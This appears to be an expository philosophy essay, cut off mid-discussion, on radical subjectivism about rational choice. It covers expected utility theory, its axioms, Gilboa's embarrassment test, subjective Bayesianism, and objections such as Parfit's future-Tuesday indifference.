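# Radical subjectivism about rational choice and whether it can apply to artificial agents

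## Preferences, beliefs and the standard theory of rational choice

Rational choice theory studies how an agent should choose among the available acts, given what it wants and believes. An agent is anything that can deliberate and act, which in this literature usually means a person. A standard of rational choice determines which of the available acts are rational, and the usual candidate is "maximise expected utility". On the orthodox view, people may want very different things without being irrational, but the same standard applies to them all. Radical subjectivism holds that an agent's own outlook determines this standard as well. How far this departs from the orthodox theory depends on what that theory contains and how much support it has.

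The theory starts from preference. An agent who prefers one option to another regards it as more desirable or choice-worthy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), most philosophers treat a preference as a judgement that explains a person's choices, whereas economists in the "revealed preference" tradition identify it with the choices or with the disposition to make them. A credence is a degree of belief, from 0 to 1. Utility is a number that represents how strongly an agent prefers an outcome. It need not track money or pleasure, and it can reflect unselfish preferences. For example, someone who would rather give to charity than dine lavishly assigns the gift the higher utility.

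Expected utility puts credences and utilities together. For an act *a*,

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*s*) × u(outcome of *a* in *s*),

where *s* runs over the possible states of the world, P(*s*) is the agent's credence in each state, and u is the agent's utility for what the act would bring about there. Multiply each utility by the matching credence and add up the products. The orthodox decision rule, meaning a rule that takes credences and utilities and returns the permitted acts, is to choose an act for which that sum is highest.

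The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker who must decide whether to carry an umbrella.

| | Rain (credence 0.6) | No rain (credence 0.4) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Leave it at home | 0 | 10 | 4 |

This walker should take the umbrella. A second walker might have the same credences and rank the outcomes in the same order, but feel less strongly about the best and worst ones. Suppose the second walker assigns 2 to getting wet, 4 to carrying the umbrella and 8 to walking dry with free hands. Taking the umbrella then scores 4 and leaving it scores 4.4, so the second walker should leave it. The rational act differs because it depends on how far apart the outcomes are in value as well as on their order. The theory applies the same calculation to both walkers, but each walker supplies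 the credences and values used in it.

### How the ingredients became the agent's own

The theory came to take utilities and probabilities from the agent only gradually, over three centuries. In 1654 Blaise Pascal, writing to Pierre Fermat about how to divide the stakes of an interrupted game, proposed valuing a gamble at its average payout in money. Buchak, in *Decision Theory*, traces how this proposal was revised. Average payout turned out to be a poor guide. Nicolas Bernoulli described a gamble with an infinite average payout that hardly anyone would pay much to play, and a person with only a dollar left has good reason not to stake it on an even chance of two if losing means going hungry. Daniel Bernoulli (in 1738) and Gabriel Cramer independently replaced money with the satisfaction it brings, which grows more slowly as a person gets richer. But Daniel Bernoulli's measure of satisfaction,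 the logarithm of total wealth, was still the same for everybody. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern allowed each person their own utility function, and in 1954 Leonard Savage allowed each person their own probabilities too. The rule for combining the two stayed the same throughout.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proposed four axioms for preferences over lotteries, which are options that yield various outcomes with known probabilities. Completeness means that for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity means that an agent who likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, also likes C at least as much as A. Independence means that an agent who likes B at least as much as A also likes a lottery with B as a prize at least as much as an otherwise identical lottery with A in its place. Many people's actual choices violate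 independence. Continuity means that if the agent ranks B between A and C, the agent is indifferent between B and some lottery over A and C.

Continuity makes it possible to measure utility. Suppose someone prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. We can offer them a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and raise the chance of Cardiff until they are indifferent between the lottery and a sure trip to Bangkok. If that happens when the chance of Cardiff is three quarters, Bangkok has a utility of 0.75 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1. The choice of 0 and 1 is arbitrary, like the fixed points of a temperature scale, so we can't use these numbers to compare one person's utility with another's.

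Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy the four axioms if and only if the agent ranks lotteries by their expected utility under some utility function. This function is unique except for its zero point and unit.

Savage's theory does not assume that the probabilities are known. In one of his examples, a cook must decide whether to break a sixth egg into an omelette without being told how likely it is to be rotten. An act assigns an outcome to every possible state, so breaking the egg into the omelette yields a six-egg omelette if the egg is good and a ruined one if it is rotten. Savage proved that if an agent's preferences over such acts satisfy a further set of axioms, including the sure-thing principle, a close relative of independence, then they fix both a utility function and a single probability function, and the agent ranks acts by expected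 utility relative to the two. Preferences can thus reveal beliefs. For example, someone who would rather win a prize if a coin lands heads than win the same prize if it lands tails presumably thinks heads more likely. However, Savage's agent must have preferences over every assignment of outcomes to states, including absurd ones such as a walk in the rain on a day without rain.

### What the theorems do not prove

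Both results concern how a theorist can represent an agent, which may differ from what the agent actually believes and desires. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, point out that one can represent a bank machine as a human teller with a tireless work ethic. They also imagine that a blow to the head gives Sherlock Holmes all of Moriarty's credences and utilities but leaves Holmes's preferences unchanged. The theorem still assigns Holmes his old credences and utilities, even though he no longer has them.

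Another gap matters more for the dispute over standards, which is that neither theorem shows that anyone *ought* to satisfy the axioms. Each theorem establishes only what follows if an agent does satisfy them, so anyone who argues from it to a duty to maximise expected utility needs a separate basis for the duty to obey the axioms. Meacham and Weisberg observe that even with that duty in place, the argument would show only that people ought to have preferences that *look like* those of a maximiser. If that is all that matters, obeying the axioms is already enough and the theorem adds nothing to the argument. Anyone who thinks the axioms bind everybody therefore needs an independent argument, and the most familiar one is that people who violate them will accept trades that leave them worse off.

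How serious the second gap is depends on what utility is. In *Decision Theory*, Thoma distinguishes realists, who think of utility as a psychological quantity such as strength of desire, from constructivists, who think of it as a convenient way of writing down preferences. A realist can say that a person has certain desires but has failed to act on them as the formula directs. For a constructivist, a person has no utility function to maximise unless their preferences satisfy the axioms, so "maximise expected utility" can only mean "have preferences that satisfy the axioms".

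How much the axioms forbid depends on how one describes the outcomes. In an example of John Broome's that Buchak discusses, Maurice prefers sightseeing in Rome to mountaineering, which frightens him, and prefers staying at home to Rome, which bores him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because he does not want to be a coward. These preferences seem to form a circle, which would violate transitivity. They do not violate it if staying at home when he could have gone mountaineering is a different outcome from staying at home when he could have gone to Rome. But if every distinction of this kind is legitimate, nobody ever violates transitivity and the axiom forbids nothing. Broome's remedy is to count two outcomes as different only where it would be rational to prefer one to the other. James Dreier's is to count them as different wherever the agent does in fact prefer one. Broome's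 rule requires a judgement about what it makes sense to care about, which a theory of pure consistency was meant to avoid. Dreier's rule relies on the agent's own preferences to distinguish outcomes, so those preferences partly determine whether the agent has violated the axioms.

### Assessing, predicting and interpreting

Expected utility theory has several uses, and a defence of it for one use may not work for another. The normative use is to work out or assess what someone should choose. Savage had this use in mind when he described the main purpose of the axioms as "to police my own decisions for consistency". The descriptive use, common in economics and psychology, is to predict what people will choose. Its predictions fail in many real situations, and researchers such as Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky have proposed replacements, but these failures do not settle whether people should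 follow the theory.

In its interpretive use, the theory helps us work out what people believe and want from what they do. In 1926, Frank Ramsey assumed that a person's preferences obey the axioms and used those preferences to measure the person's degrees of belief. Donald Davidson and David Lewis later held that understanding behaviour as action involves some such assumption, so that a creature whose preferences showed no coherent pattern would be unintelligible. The assumption has to allow for lapses. Buchak describes someone who generally carries an umbrella when the forecast chance of rain is at least 50 per cent, but once leaves it behind when rain is nearly certain. We still say that she finds an umbrella only a moderate burden compared with getting wet, and attribute the exception to carelessness or something similar.

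José Luis Bermúdez argues that no single version of the theory can guide, assess and explain a choice all at once. Buchak (2009) finds this largely convincing in *Decision Theory and Rationality*, a review of Bermúdez's book of the same name. The conflict between guidance and assessment matters most here. A person deliberating can use only what she believes and wants, but an outside judge may also fault her for framing the problem badly or overlooking something.

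### Coherence and reasons

That contrast is close to the one between structural and substantive rationality. Structural rationality is coherence among an agent's attitudes, while substantive rationality is responding correctly to the reasons one has. Fogal and Worsnip (2021), in *Which Reasons?*, illustrate the difference with Talia, who intends to count the blades of grass in her garden although it gives her little pleasure, serves no purpose and keeps her from better things. Her intention is a substantive failing because she has too little reason to do this. She also knows that she must keep track of the count to finish it, but cannot be bothered to. This is a structural failing, because she intends an end without intending the means she knows is necessary. Yet it would be odd to say that she has good reason to keep track, since the project was never worth doing.

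An agent can make its beliefs more coherent by making them fit the evidence less well. Tom believes that he is Superman and that Superman can fly, but also that he cannot fly. His brother Tim shares the first two beliefs and concludes that he can fly. Tim's beliefs are more coherent than Tom's, but they fit the evidence less well. Not everyone accepts that coherence and fit with the evidence are two kinds of rationality. Broome, for example, has held that rationality consists only in coherence.

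Fogal and Worsnip distinguish the reasons a person has relative to the facts, to the evidence, and to that person's own beliefs. Someone might believe that a glass of petrol is gin and tonic. The evidence supports this belief if it looks and smells like gin and tonic and a barman has just served it on request, but not if it looks and smells like petrol and is standing in a mechanic's garage.

| Reasons relative to | Petrol served as gin and tonic | Petrol in the garage |
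|---|---|---|
| The facts | Favour refraining | Favour refraining |
| The evidence | Favour drinking | Favour refraining |
| The agent's beliefs | Favour drinking | Favour drinking |

They argue that substantive rationality depends on the evidence. Nobody is irrational for missing a fact they could not have known, so the drinker in the bar can't be faulted for that. The drinker in the garage is plainly irrational, even though their actions match their beliefs.

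Expected utility theory, at least in its usual form, is a structural theory. Its axioms concern how preferences fit together. Talia would satisfy them if she ranked a complete count of the grass above everything else and kept careful track. Thoma remarks that the theory is at best incomplete for those who think some ends are irrational in themselves.

### Hume on ends

David Hume denied that reason requires us to have any particular ends. Reason, he wrote in the *Treatise of Human Nature*, "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". We can use it to learn what is true and what leads to what, but reasoning alone cannot give us a desire. We can criticise a passion only when it rests on a false belief, or when the person chooses means that will not achieve the end. Without such a mistake, in Hume's notorious example, someone who would rather see the whole world destroyed than suffer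 a scratched finger breaks no rule of reason. Immanuel Kant held instead that reason can move us by itself, through principles that every reasoner would recognise.

Economists often cite Hume as the ancestor of their theory, but Sugden (1991), in *Rational Choice*, argues that the theory is much stronger than Hume's view can support. Sugden imagines Jane, who must choose between £10 for certain and £15,000 if a fair coin lands heads ten times running, a chance of 1 in 1,024. Jane wants the large sum badly and the small one mildly, and cannot strike a balance. Her indecision cannot be treated as indifference. She would still be undecided if the sure sum were £10.01, so transitivity would make her indifferent between £10 and £10.01, when in fact she prefers £10.01. Jane's attitudes do not fit the axioms, but she has no false belief and has not chosen a bad means to anything. Her desires do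 not settle the question, and on Hume's account whether they settle it is a fact about her psychology that is not open to criticism.

Hume did keep one test that is the same for everyone, which is whether they choose adequate means to their ends. When outcomes are uncertain, however, it is unclear what this test requires. Under expected utility theory, one should prefer the act that does best on average, given one's own credences and utilities. Buchak calls this a substantive claim, and notes that one can ask whether a person's norm for combining credences and utilities is reasonable, as well as whether the credences and utilities themselves are. Hume argued that reason cannot judge ends, and Savage allowed reasonable people with the same evidence to have different credences. This raises the question of why the norm for combining them should not also be the agent's own.

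## What radical subjectivism claims

According to radical subjectivism, an act *a* is rational for an agent X if and only if X's own standard of rational choice permits *a*. If X's standard is to maximise expected utility, it is irrational for X to do anything else. If another agent Y's standard is to avoid the worst possible outcome, it is rational for Y to do so even when another act has much higher expected utility, and X would be wrong to call Y irrational.

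Under radical subjectivism, people act irrationally when they violate their own standards. For example, someone whose standard is to sleep on every large decision violates it by signing for a house at the first viewing. Philosophers dispute how much room the view leaves for such lapses. People can also be wrong about whether an act is rational, since they can adopt a rule and then miscalculate what it requires. The view also applies to people who reject it. If radical subjectivism is true, someone who believes that all rational people maximise expected utility is irrational not to maximise it, but is mistaken that the same holds for everyone else.

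The definition does not specify what makes a standard X's own. It could be the standard X endorses at the moment, is steadily disposed to endorse, or would endorse after reflection.

### How much the agent decides

Theories of rational choice differ in how much they leave to the agent. The least permissive leave only the agent's ends. More permissive theories add, in order, prior credences (those the agent holds before seeing any evidence), the attitude to risk, the decision rule, and finally whether the agent's choices need to cohere at all. Radical subjectivism is the most permissive theory and leaves all of these to the agent.

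Two agents who differ only in their ends must each choose between $400 for sure and a ticket with a 50% chance of $1,000 and otherwise nothing. The first values money in proportion to its amount, so that each dollar adds one unit of utility. For this agent, the ticket has an expected utility of 0.5 × 1,000 = 500, against 400 for the sure sum, so it should take the ticket. The second owes exactly $400 in rent tonight and cares only about paying it. This agent should take the sure sum, because the ticket has only a 50% chance of covering the rent.

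Suppose the first agent can decide what to believe about the ticket. If the agent distrusts the seller and has a credence of only 0.3 in winning, the ticket is worth 300 and the agent should take the $400. Above a credence of 0.4, the agent should take the ticket.

An agent's attitude to risk can also reverse the choice. Suppose the agent again accepts the 50% figure, but its utility is now the square root of the amount, so each extra dollar matters less than the one before. The sure $400 has a utility of 20, while the ticket has an expected utility of half the square root of 1,000, or about 15.8, so the agent should refuse the ticket. It should prefer any sure sum above $250 to the ticket, and should prefer the ticket to $400 only if its credence in winning is above about 0.63. All the agents so far, including the two walkers with the umbrella, maximise expected utility.

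That changes when the decision rule is also up to the agent. An agent might compare only the worst result of each option, which is $400 for the sure sum and nothing for the ticket. It would then take the $400 even if the ticket had a 99% chance of winning. A less drastic rule appears in *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model* (Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2010), for an agent who lacks the information to settle on one probability and works with a set of them. The agent calculates each option's expected utility under every probability in the set and judges the option by the lowest result. If the chance of winning could be anything from 0.3 to 0.7, and utility is again proportional to money, the ticket counts as 300 and the agent refuses it. If the range is 0.45 to 0.55, the ticket counts as 450 and the agent takes it.

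Agents who follow a worst-case rule still rank their options in a consistent order. The most radical form of subjectivism doesn't require even this consistency. An agent whose standard is "follow the first impulse" may buy the ticket in the morning and refuse an identical one in the afternoon, with no change in beliefs or wants, and neither choice is irrational for that agent.

| What the theory newly leaves to the agent | Example of an agent | Score of $400 | Score of the ticket | Choice |
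|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ends | Values money in proportion to its amount | 400 | 500 | Ticket |
| Prior credences | The same, but with a credence of 0.3 in winning | 400 | 300 | $400 |
| Attitude to risk | Utility is the square root of the amount | 20 | 15.8 | $400 |
| Decision rule | Looks only at the worst result | 400 | 0 | $400 |
| Demand for coherence | Follows the first impulse | None | None | Either |

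The orthodox view, or moderate subjectivism, leaves even the attitude to risk to the agent but requires everyone to use the same decision rule. Some theorists think that the shape of a utility function cannot capture every reasonable attitude to risk. If they are right, leaving that attitude to the agent already means changing the rule. A compromise view would let agents choose their decision rule as long as their preferences remain transitive.

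Three of the agents in the table take the $400 for different reasons, so we can't tell from the choice alone which standard an agent has. But theories higher and lower on the ladder disagree about whether particular choices are rational. If an agent values money in proportion to its amount, accepts that the chance of winning is 50%, and still refuses the ticket, a moderate subjectivist who accepts expected utility theory must say that the refusal is irrational. For a radical subjectivist, the answer depends on the agent's standard. Refusing is rational if the standard is to look only at the worst result, but irrational if the standard is to maximise expected utility and the agent has multiplied wrongly.

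### Gilboa's embarrassment test

The most developed version of the idea in decision theory comes from the economist Itzhak Gilboa. *Rationality and the Bayesian Paradigm* (Gilboa 2014) presents it as the next step in a long trend toward prescribing less. Eighteenth- and nineteenth-century philosophers were willing to say what a rational person should think and do. Economists in the early twentieth century asked only for consistency, and by the end of the century it was no longer obvious which kind of consistency to ask for. Gilboa suggests leaving that to the agent as well. Just as people differ in how much they value wealth, "they may vary in the way they cherish transitivity".

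Gilboa defines behaviour as irrational for a person if they feel uneasy or embarrassed when someone analyses it for them. The analysis may not include new facts, so a gambler who regrets a bet only because it lost has not been irrational. People are also not irrational for failing to see something they could not have worked out at the time.

Gilboa's examples are framing effects and chess. In a framing effect, people choose differently when someone describes the same options in different words. Gilboa has taught many classes in which students did this, and none of them tried to defend their choices, so framing effects are probably irrational for most people. Nobody plays chess perfectly, even though a theorem from 1913 implies that logic alone determines perfect play, at least if the rules keep the game finite. Most players are not embarrassed to learn of the theorem, and it doesn't improve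 their game, so playing imperfectly is not irrational for them.

In *Questions in Decision Theory* (Gilboa 2010), the decision maker is "the final judge of rationality". The decision maker judges after analysis, so the judgement may conflict with the standard they started with. An agent who follows first impulses could be mortified to see a list of the resulting choices. Those choices were then irrational for this agent, even though the agent's standard at the time permitted them. If the list doesn't bother the agent, the choices were rational for that agent.

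Gilboa admits that many theorists will see serious weaknesses in this definition. We can't tell whether people are rational from their choices alone, because we also need to know how they feel about those choices, and they might hide or fake this. Surveys and experiments have to settle which axioms count as requirements of rationality, and the results may vary with education and culture. People can also count as rational because they fail to understand an argument. Suppose two people violate the independence axiom in the same way and a theorist explains it to both of them. Under this definition, the one who understands and wants to change the choice was irrational, while the one who doesn't understand was rational.

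Gilboa accepts these drawbacks because the definition is useful. Teaching people a theory makes sense if they are embarrassed to learn that they violate it. Otherwise, teaching will probably achieve little, and theorists should change the theory to fit what people do. This is a good reason to find out whether people are embarrassed, but a weaker reason to define rationality that way. An objectivist could run the same surveys and conclude that some people are irrational and not embarrassed by it.

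In a related test, Gilboa and colleagues call a choice objectively rational if the person making it can convince others that it is right, and subjectively rational if others cannot convince that person that it is wrong. Suppose again that utility is proportional to money and that the evidence puts the chance of winning somewhere between 0.3 and 0.7. The ticket is then worth between $300 and $700. Nobody can prove that it is better or worse than $400, so neither choice is objectively rational. The agent still has to choose, and either choice may be subjectively rational if the agent can defend it.

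They use this distinction to defend some violations of independence. Imagine one ticket that wins if an unfamiliar coin lands heads and another that wins if it lands tails. A person who knows nothing about the coin might be indifferent between the tickets. Independence then implies that this person should also be indifferent between getting the heads ticket outright and tossing a fair coin to decide which ticket they get. But unlike the heads ticket, the toss guarantees an even chance of winning however biased the unfamiliar coin is. A person could prefer the toss for this reason without embarrassment. The paper concludes that the acceptability of axioms is "ultimately a subjective matter that may depend on culture or personality".

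Experimenters have since tried to find out which violations people stand by. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, asked subjects which axioms they wanted their choices to satisfy, had them choose between lotteries, and let them reconsider when the two conflicted. Many subjects wanted to follow the axioms and changed their choices to fit them. Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, worried that the original design made the axioms look too attractive because it presented them alongside deliberately implausible rules. They removed those rules, displayed the lotteries so that subjects could see what they might come to regret, and let everyone revise. About 70% of the violations they could clearly interpret were intentional, meaning that subjects kept violating the axiom and in the end did not endorse it. They could classify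 almost half of their subjects, and 52% of these intentionally violated at least one axiom.

Whether people treat violations as mistakes may depend on the axiom. *Reconsidering mistakes* (Bayle, Dubois and Varaine 2026) reanalyses Nielsen and Rehbeck's data one axiom at a time and finds that subjects treated violations as mistakes only for transitivity and for the independence of irrelevant alternatives, roughly the principle that removing an option you would not have chosen should not change your choice. In Herweg and colleagues' results, however, intentional violations outnumbered mistakes for transitivity too. Bayle and colleagues suggest that people may not notice when they violate the more complicated axioms. If so, some people who stand by their choices have considered an axiom and rejected it, while others have not understood it. Gilboa's test counts both groups as rational. But for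 a radical subjectivist who thinks that a person's own standard is the one they would endorse on reflection, only the first group's persistence is good evidence of that standard.

### Similar views

Some economists of the Austrian school and their allies, including G. L. S. Shackle, Ludwig Lachmann and James Buchanan, use the name "radical subjectivism" for a different thesis. They hold that costs and benefits exist only from the point of view of the person choosing, and that the future is open. In *Radical Subjectivism*, O'Neill (2000) takes the open future to be the core of their position. When an entrepreneur wonders whether enough customers will buy a new product, the older Austrian view is that there is already a true answer, though nobody can know it. The radical subjectivists say that there is no answer yet, because it depends on choices that people have still to make. O'Neill points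 out that this idea goes back to Aristotle's discussion of whether it is already true that there will be a sea battle tomorrow, and that it can be stated without mentioning subjectivity. It also doesn't determine whose standard the entrepreneur should meet, since someone could believe both that the future is open and that everyone should maximise expected utility.

Permissivism is the view that more than one response to the same situation can be rational. Radical subjectivism usually implies this too, but for a different reason. When Gilboa was writing in 2014, scientists had not agreed whether mobile phones damage health, so a person who wanted only to live as long as possible could reasonably use one or avoid one. The same person could not reasonably smoke, because the evidence against smoking was conclusive. A permissivist can say that both choices about the phone are rational while the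 evidence is unsettled, and that only one will be rational for everybody with that goal once it is settled. For a radical subjectivist, even a smoker with that goal may be rational, if the smoker's own standard allows people to ignore such evidence.

An agent's own standard can also be stricter than permissivism. Suppose A has a credence of 0.6 in some event, B has 0.4, and neither can convince the other. A permissivist may say both are rational. Gilboa imagines A wondering whether to feel comfortable with an estimate A cannot justify. If A's own standard forbids arbitrary estimates, A is irrational to settle on 0.6, even though nobody can show that 0.6 is wrong. Gilboa uses cases like this to argue that rationality does not require people to have a precise probability for everything.

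Contextualism is a view about the word "rational". *A Contextualist Decision Theory* (Afroogh, 2021) defends a version in which how much care a decision needs before we can call it rational depends on the situation, especially the stakes. A person can rationally enter a lottery on a rough hunch when about ten dollars is at stake, but she would be irrational to rely on a hunch when choosing a heart transplant for her daughter, and should consult experts. A local shopkeeper can rationally act on one marketing consultant's advice, but Google can't. The standard varies with the situation, but the agent doesn't set it, so the mother can't make a hunch good enough by adopting the principle that hunches are good enough. Afroogh also keeps part of the standard fixed, because he thinks it is contradictory to call a decision instrumentally rational if it fails to maximise expected utility in a broad,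 non-technical sense.

Normative anti-realism denies that there are facts about what people ought to do that are independent of anyone's attitudes. It concerns what claims about rationality amount to, whereas radical subjectivism concerns which acts are rational. One can hold either view without the other. An anti-realist may think that "everyone should maximise expected utility" only expresses an attitude, but have that attitude and apply it to everyone. A realist may think it an objective fact that each person's own standard determines what is rational for them.

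Gilboa says he has never understood metaphysics, and tries to explain objectivity without appealing to anything outside people's minds. For example, if two people guess that a room is ten metres wide, their agreement becomes more objective when there is a tape measure on the floor, because each can then expect a third person to give the same figure. A standard of rationality could be objective in this sense if almost everyone who thought about it would come to accept it, but this would not show that the standard binds the few who would not accept it.

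### Subjective Bayesianism

Radical subjective Bayesianism is the closest view in name and spirit, but it concerns belief, not choice. It allows any credences that obey the laws of probability, provided that people update them by conditionalisation, which means that a person's new credence in any claim equals their old credence in that claim given what they have learned. Both requirements apply to everyone, so someone who has a credence of 0.7 that it will rain tomorrow and 0.7 that it will not is irrational, even if their own standard permits it. A radical subjectivist who extended their view from acts to beliefs would have to disagree.

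Hardly anyone now defends subjective Bayesianism in this form. De Canson's *Why Subjectivism?* describes two common objections. The first is that the view demands too much, because obeying the laws of probability requires certainty about every logical truth, however complicated, and nobody can manage that. The second is that it demands too little, because it allows someone to be almost certain that the sun will not rise tomorrow.

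De Canson replies that both objections assume the telic conception of rationality, on which a state of belief is rational if it stands in the right relation to the aim of inquiry, such as having accurate beliefs or acting successfully. Being almost certain that the sun will not rise is a bad way to achieve either aim. On the poric conception (from *poros*, Greek for the means to an end), a state of belief is rational if the person's means of inquiry warrant it.

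The defence assumes that people have just two means of inquiry, reason and observation. As a concession to opponents, de Canson supposes that people have both perfectly. Perfect reason would make them certain of every truth knowable without observation, and perfect observation would make them certain of everything they have observed. Subjective Bayesianism requires these certainties. But people still could not learn anything from reason or observation about what they have not observed, including whether the sun will rise tomorrow. So no particular credence about the sunrise is warranted, and rationality does not require one.

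On this reading, the requirement of certainty is a concession meant to show that even ideal inquirers would have no grounds for a particular credence about tomorrow. It does not apply to real people, who could not meet it. This reading also makes the complaint that subjective Bayesianism demands too little unpersuasive, because the complaint appeals to the aims of inquiry and the poric conception is about means.

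The obvious reply is that reason and observation might work together. John Maynard Keynes thought that we can know by reasoning the logical relations of probability between evidence and hypotheses, and that these relations determine how confident we should be about the unobserved. Ramsey answered that he could not perceive any such relations, and suspected that others could not either, since they agreed so little about them. De Canson's argument fails if Keynes was right, and otherwise leads to scepticism about induction, a consequence de Canson acknowledges and finds deeply unwelcome.

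De Canson's main evidence that Bayesians need the poric conception anyway is that many of them think it irrational to be completely certain about something one has not observed. They usually argue that such certainty can lead to disastrous bets or make it impossible to learn that one was wrong. But as the philosopher Alan Hájek points out, an omniscient god would be just as certain, and the certainty would do it no harm. The difference seems to be that the god has a way of knowing and we do not, which is a poric consideration. However, this consideration also seems to count against every intermediate credence about the unobserved, not just against certainty.

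None of this gives people authority over their own standards. On the poric conception, their credences about tomorrow are unconstrained because they have no grounds for any particular credence, and adopting a different standard could not create grounds. De Canson also sets aside why credences should be additive, a requirement that the forecast of 0.7 for both rain and no rain violates. The familiar arguments for additivity are telic. According to the best known, people with incoherent credences will accept bets that together guarantee a loss.

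## Senter's argument and the case for radical subjectivism

A case for radical subjectivism has to explain why people should have authority over the standards we use to judge their choices. Senter holds that rationality may be radically subjective. Senter's text was not available, so the argument below is a reconstruction of the strongest general case for that thesis.

1. A person's ends answer only to that person's own attitudes.
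2. Thoughtful people disagree about standards of choice as well as about ends, and every argument meant to settle the disagreement relies on a standard that the dissenter may reject.
3. A standard has no authority over a person who could not come to accept it from their own outlook.
4. Therefore, each person's own standard determines which acts are rational for that person.

Moderate subjectivists already accept the premise about ends. They also assume that a single theory of rational choice suits all agents all the time, an assumption Afroogh calls "Invariantism". The premises about disagreement and authority count against that assumption.

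### Ends and attitudes

Suppose you want to persuade a friend to learn the piano. You can point out that she loves music, or that she has been looking for something to do in the evenings. If she wants nothing that playing the piano would bring her, it is hard to see what else you could appeal to. *Instrumental and Non-Instrumental Practical Reasoning* (1991), a Harvard dissertation, attacks this line of thought but concedes that it is natural. This line of thought leads to the view, as Fehige defines it in *Instrumentalism*, that our choice of means can be more or less rational but our ends cannot. Fehige adds that the view's plausibility depends on how much we build into the notion of an end. If any passing urge counts as an end, it is much harder to believe that ends are beyond criticism.

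The premise is most plausible in choices between equally good options. In *When Reasons Run Out*, Kay gives the example of Ann, who likes vanilla ice cream and detests chocolate. Ann knows that neither flavour is objectively better, yet it seems plainly sensible for her to choose vanilla. Subjectivists about reasons can say that her liking vanilla is itself a reason to choose it. Objectivists, who think that reasons come from features of the options that do not depend on her attitudes, need another explanation.

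Derek Parfit and T. M. Scanlon held that the reason in such cases comes from pleasure, and that Ann's liking for vanilla is only evidence that she will enjoy it. David Sobel replied that if a pleasure is an experience one likes, Ann's reason still depends on her attitudes. If it is instead an experience with a certain feel, then people who care nothing for that feel, or even dislike it, would have a reason to seek it. Kay adds that pleasure is often not at stake. An employer who must choose between two equally deserving candidates may be drawn to one of them, and this seems to matter even if neither appointment would be more enjoyable.

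Objectivists might instead compare Ann's liking to the toss of a coin. She has to choose somehow, and following her liking is a quick way to do it. Kay prefers this account but finds it incomplete, because liking vanilla is a positive attitude towards vanilla and a coin landing heads is not. Kay proposes that when people cannot base a choice on what they judge they have most reason to do, structural rationality permits them to choose what they favour, without making the favouring a reason. If this is right, Ann's attitudes decide her choice only because nothing else does, and the example gives little support to the claim that attitudes are *always* the only standard for ends.

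### Future-Tuesday indifference

The best-known objection to that claim is a case in which something else seems to settle the matter. In an interview, Parfit (1995) begins with people who sometimes postpone an ordeal even though they know that the delay will make it worse. He thinks that the delay gives them no reason to do this, since the ordeal will be no less painful when it comes and they will still be the ones who suffer it. He compares them with an imaginary man who cares equally about all of his future except for future Tuesdays, about which he does not care at all. Offered a choice between agony next Tuesday and mild pain next Wednesday, the man picks the agony, even though he knows how much it will hurt and that he will be the one it hurts.

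This man can rank all his options without violating any axiom of expected utility theory. Suppose each unit of pain has a utility of 0 on a future Tuesday and −1 on any other day. Ten units on Wednesday then have a utility of −10, and a hundred units on Tuesday have a utility of 0. The case is therefore as much a problem for moderate subjectivism as for radical subjectivism.

Sharon Street has defended the man who is indifferent to his pain on future Tuesdays, and *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) sets out Street's defence and answers it. Street distinguishes two versions of the story. In one, his preferences change at midnight. On Monday he books an agonising operation for the next day, and on Tuesday he tries desperately to get out of it. His earlier and later selves conflict, almost as if a different person took over his body once a week, and we may be bothered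 by how he treats that person. In the other version, he stays indifferent throughout Tuesday. Street calls this man Indy and suggests that he would meet the pain calmly, as a Buddhist monk might distance himself from the heat of hot coals. If so, Indy does not really suffer on Tuesdays, and his preference looks less strange.

The reply is that Indy is not indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays just because of the date. If someone locked him in a dungeon without a calendar, he could work out that it was Tuesday by noticing that he had stopped minding the pain. His preference may therefore depend on how the pain feels and not on the date. To test which matters to him, we can imagine a machine that can produce any experience and give Indy a choice. He can suffer intensely on Tuesday, after being brainwashed if necessary into thinking it is Wednesday so that he cannot detach himself from the pain,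 or he can suffer moderately on Wednesday. If he chooses Wednesday, he does care about suffering on Tuesdays and was merely lucky enough not to have any. If he chooses Tuesday, he seems as irrational as Parfit's original man.

A subjectivist can accept that Indy chooses Tuesday but deny that he is irrational. We can hardly imagine ignoring agony because of the name of the day, so when we try to, we probably picture someone like ourselves making a terrible mistake. Most people who claimed to be indifferent would turn out to care about pain on any day, and would be violating their own standards. Someone who truly did not care, even after thinking hard about what Tuesday would be like, would be very odd, but he would not have overlooked any fact.

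This answer is consistent, but it requires giving up the judgement that something is wrong with choosing agony over mild pain because the agony falls on a Tuesday. That judgement is about as firm as any people make about rational choice, and probably firmer than the judgement that preferences must be transitive. Anyone who trusts such judgements enough to argue from them elsewhere should think that at least one end is open to criticism. But that would not give everyone the same decision rule. Discounting pain by the day of the week could be irrational even if it is up to each of us how to weigh a small chance of disaster.

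### Wedgwood on preference

Even someone untroubled by Parfit's case must assume that preferences can guide a rational choice. Wedgwood argues in *Must rational intentions maximize utility?* that they cannot. Wedgwood assumes that a rational choice maximises the expectation of some kind of value. "Neo-Humeans" think this value is utility, which depends on the agent's preferences, while "neo-Aristotelians", including Wedgwood, think it is a kind of goodness. To argue against the neo-Humeans, Wedgwood examines the mental states that people might mean by "preference" and considers whether any of them would fit the axioms of expected utility theory.

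In everyday English, to prefer one thing to another often means to like it more. But you can like a 600-page work of philosophy for its insights and dislike it for its prose, so that in one way you like reading it more than not reading it, and in another way you like it less. Wedgwood sees nothing irrational in such mixed feelings, but they do not produce a consistent ranking. One could instead define a preference as what someone desires *all things considered*. Such a desire would have to result from reasoning, however, which makes it more like a choice or a judgement than a liking.

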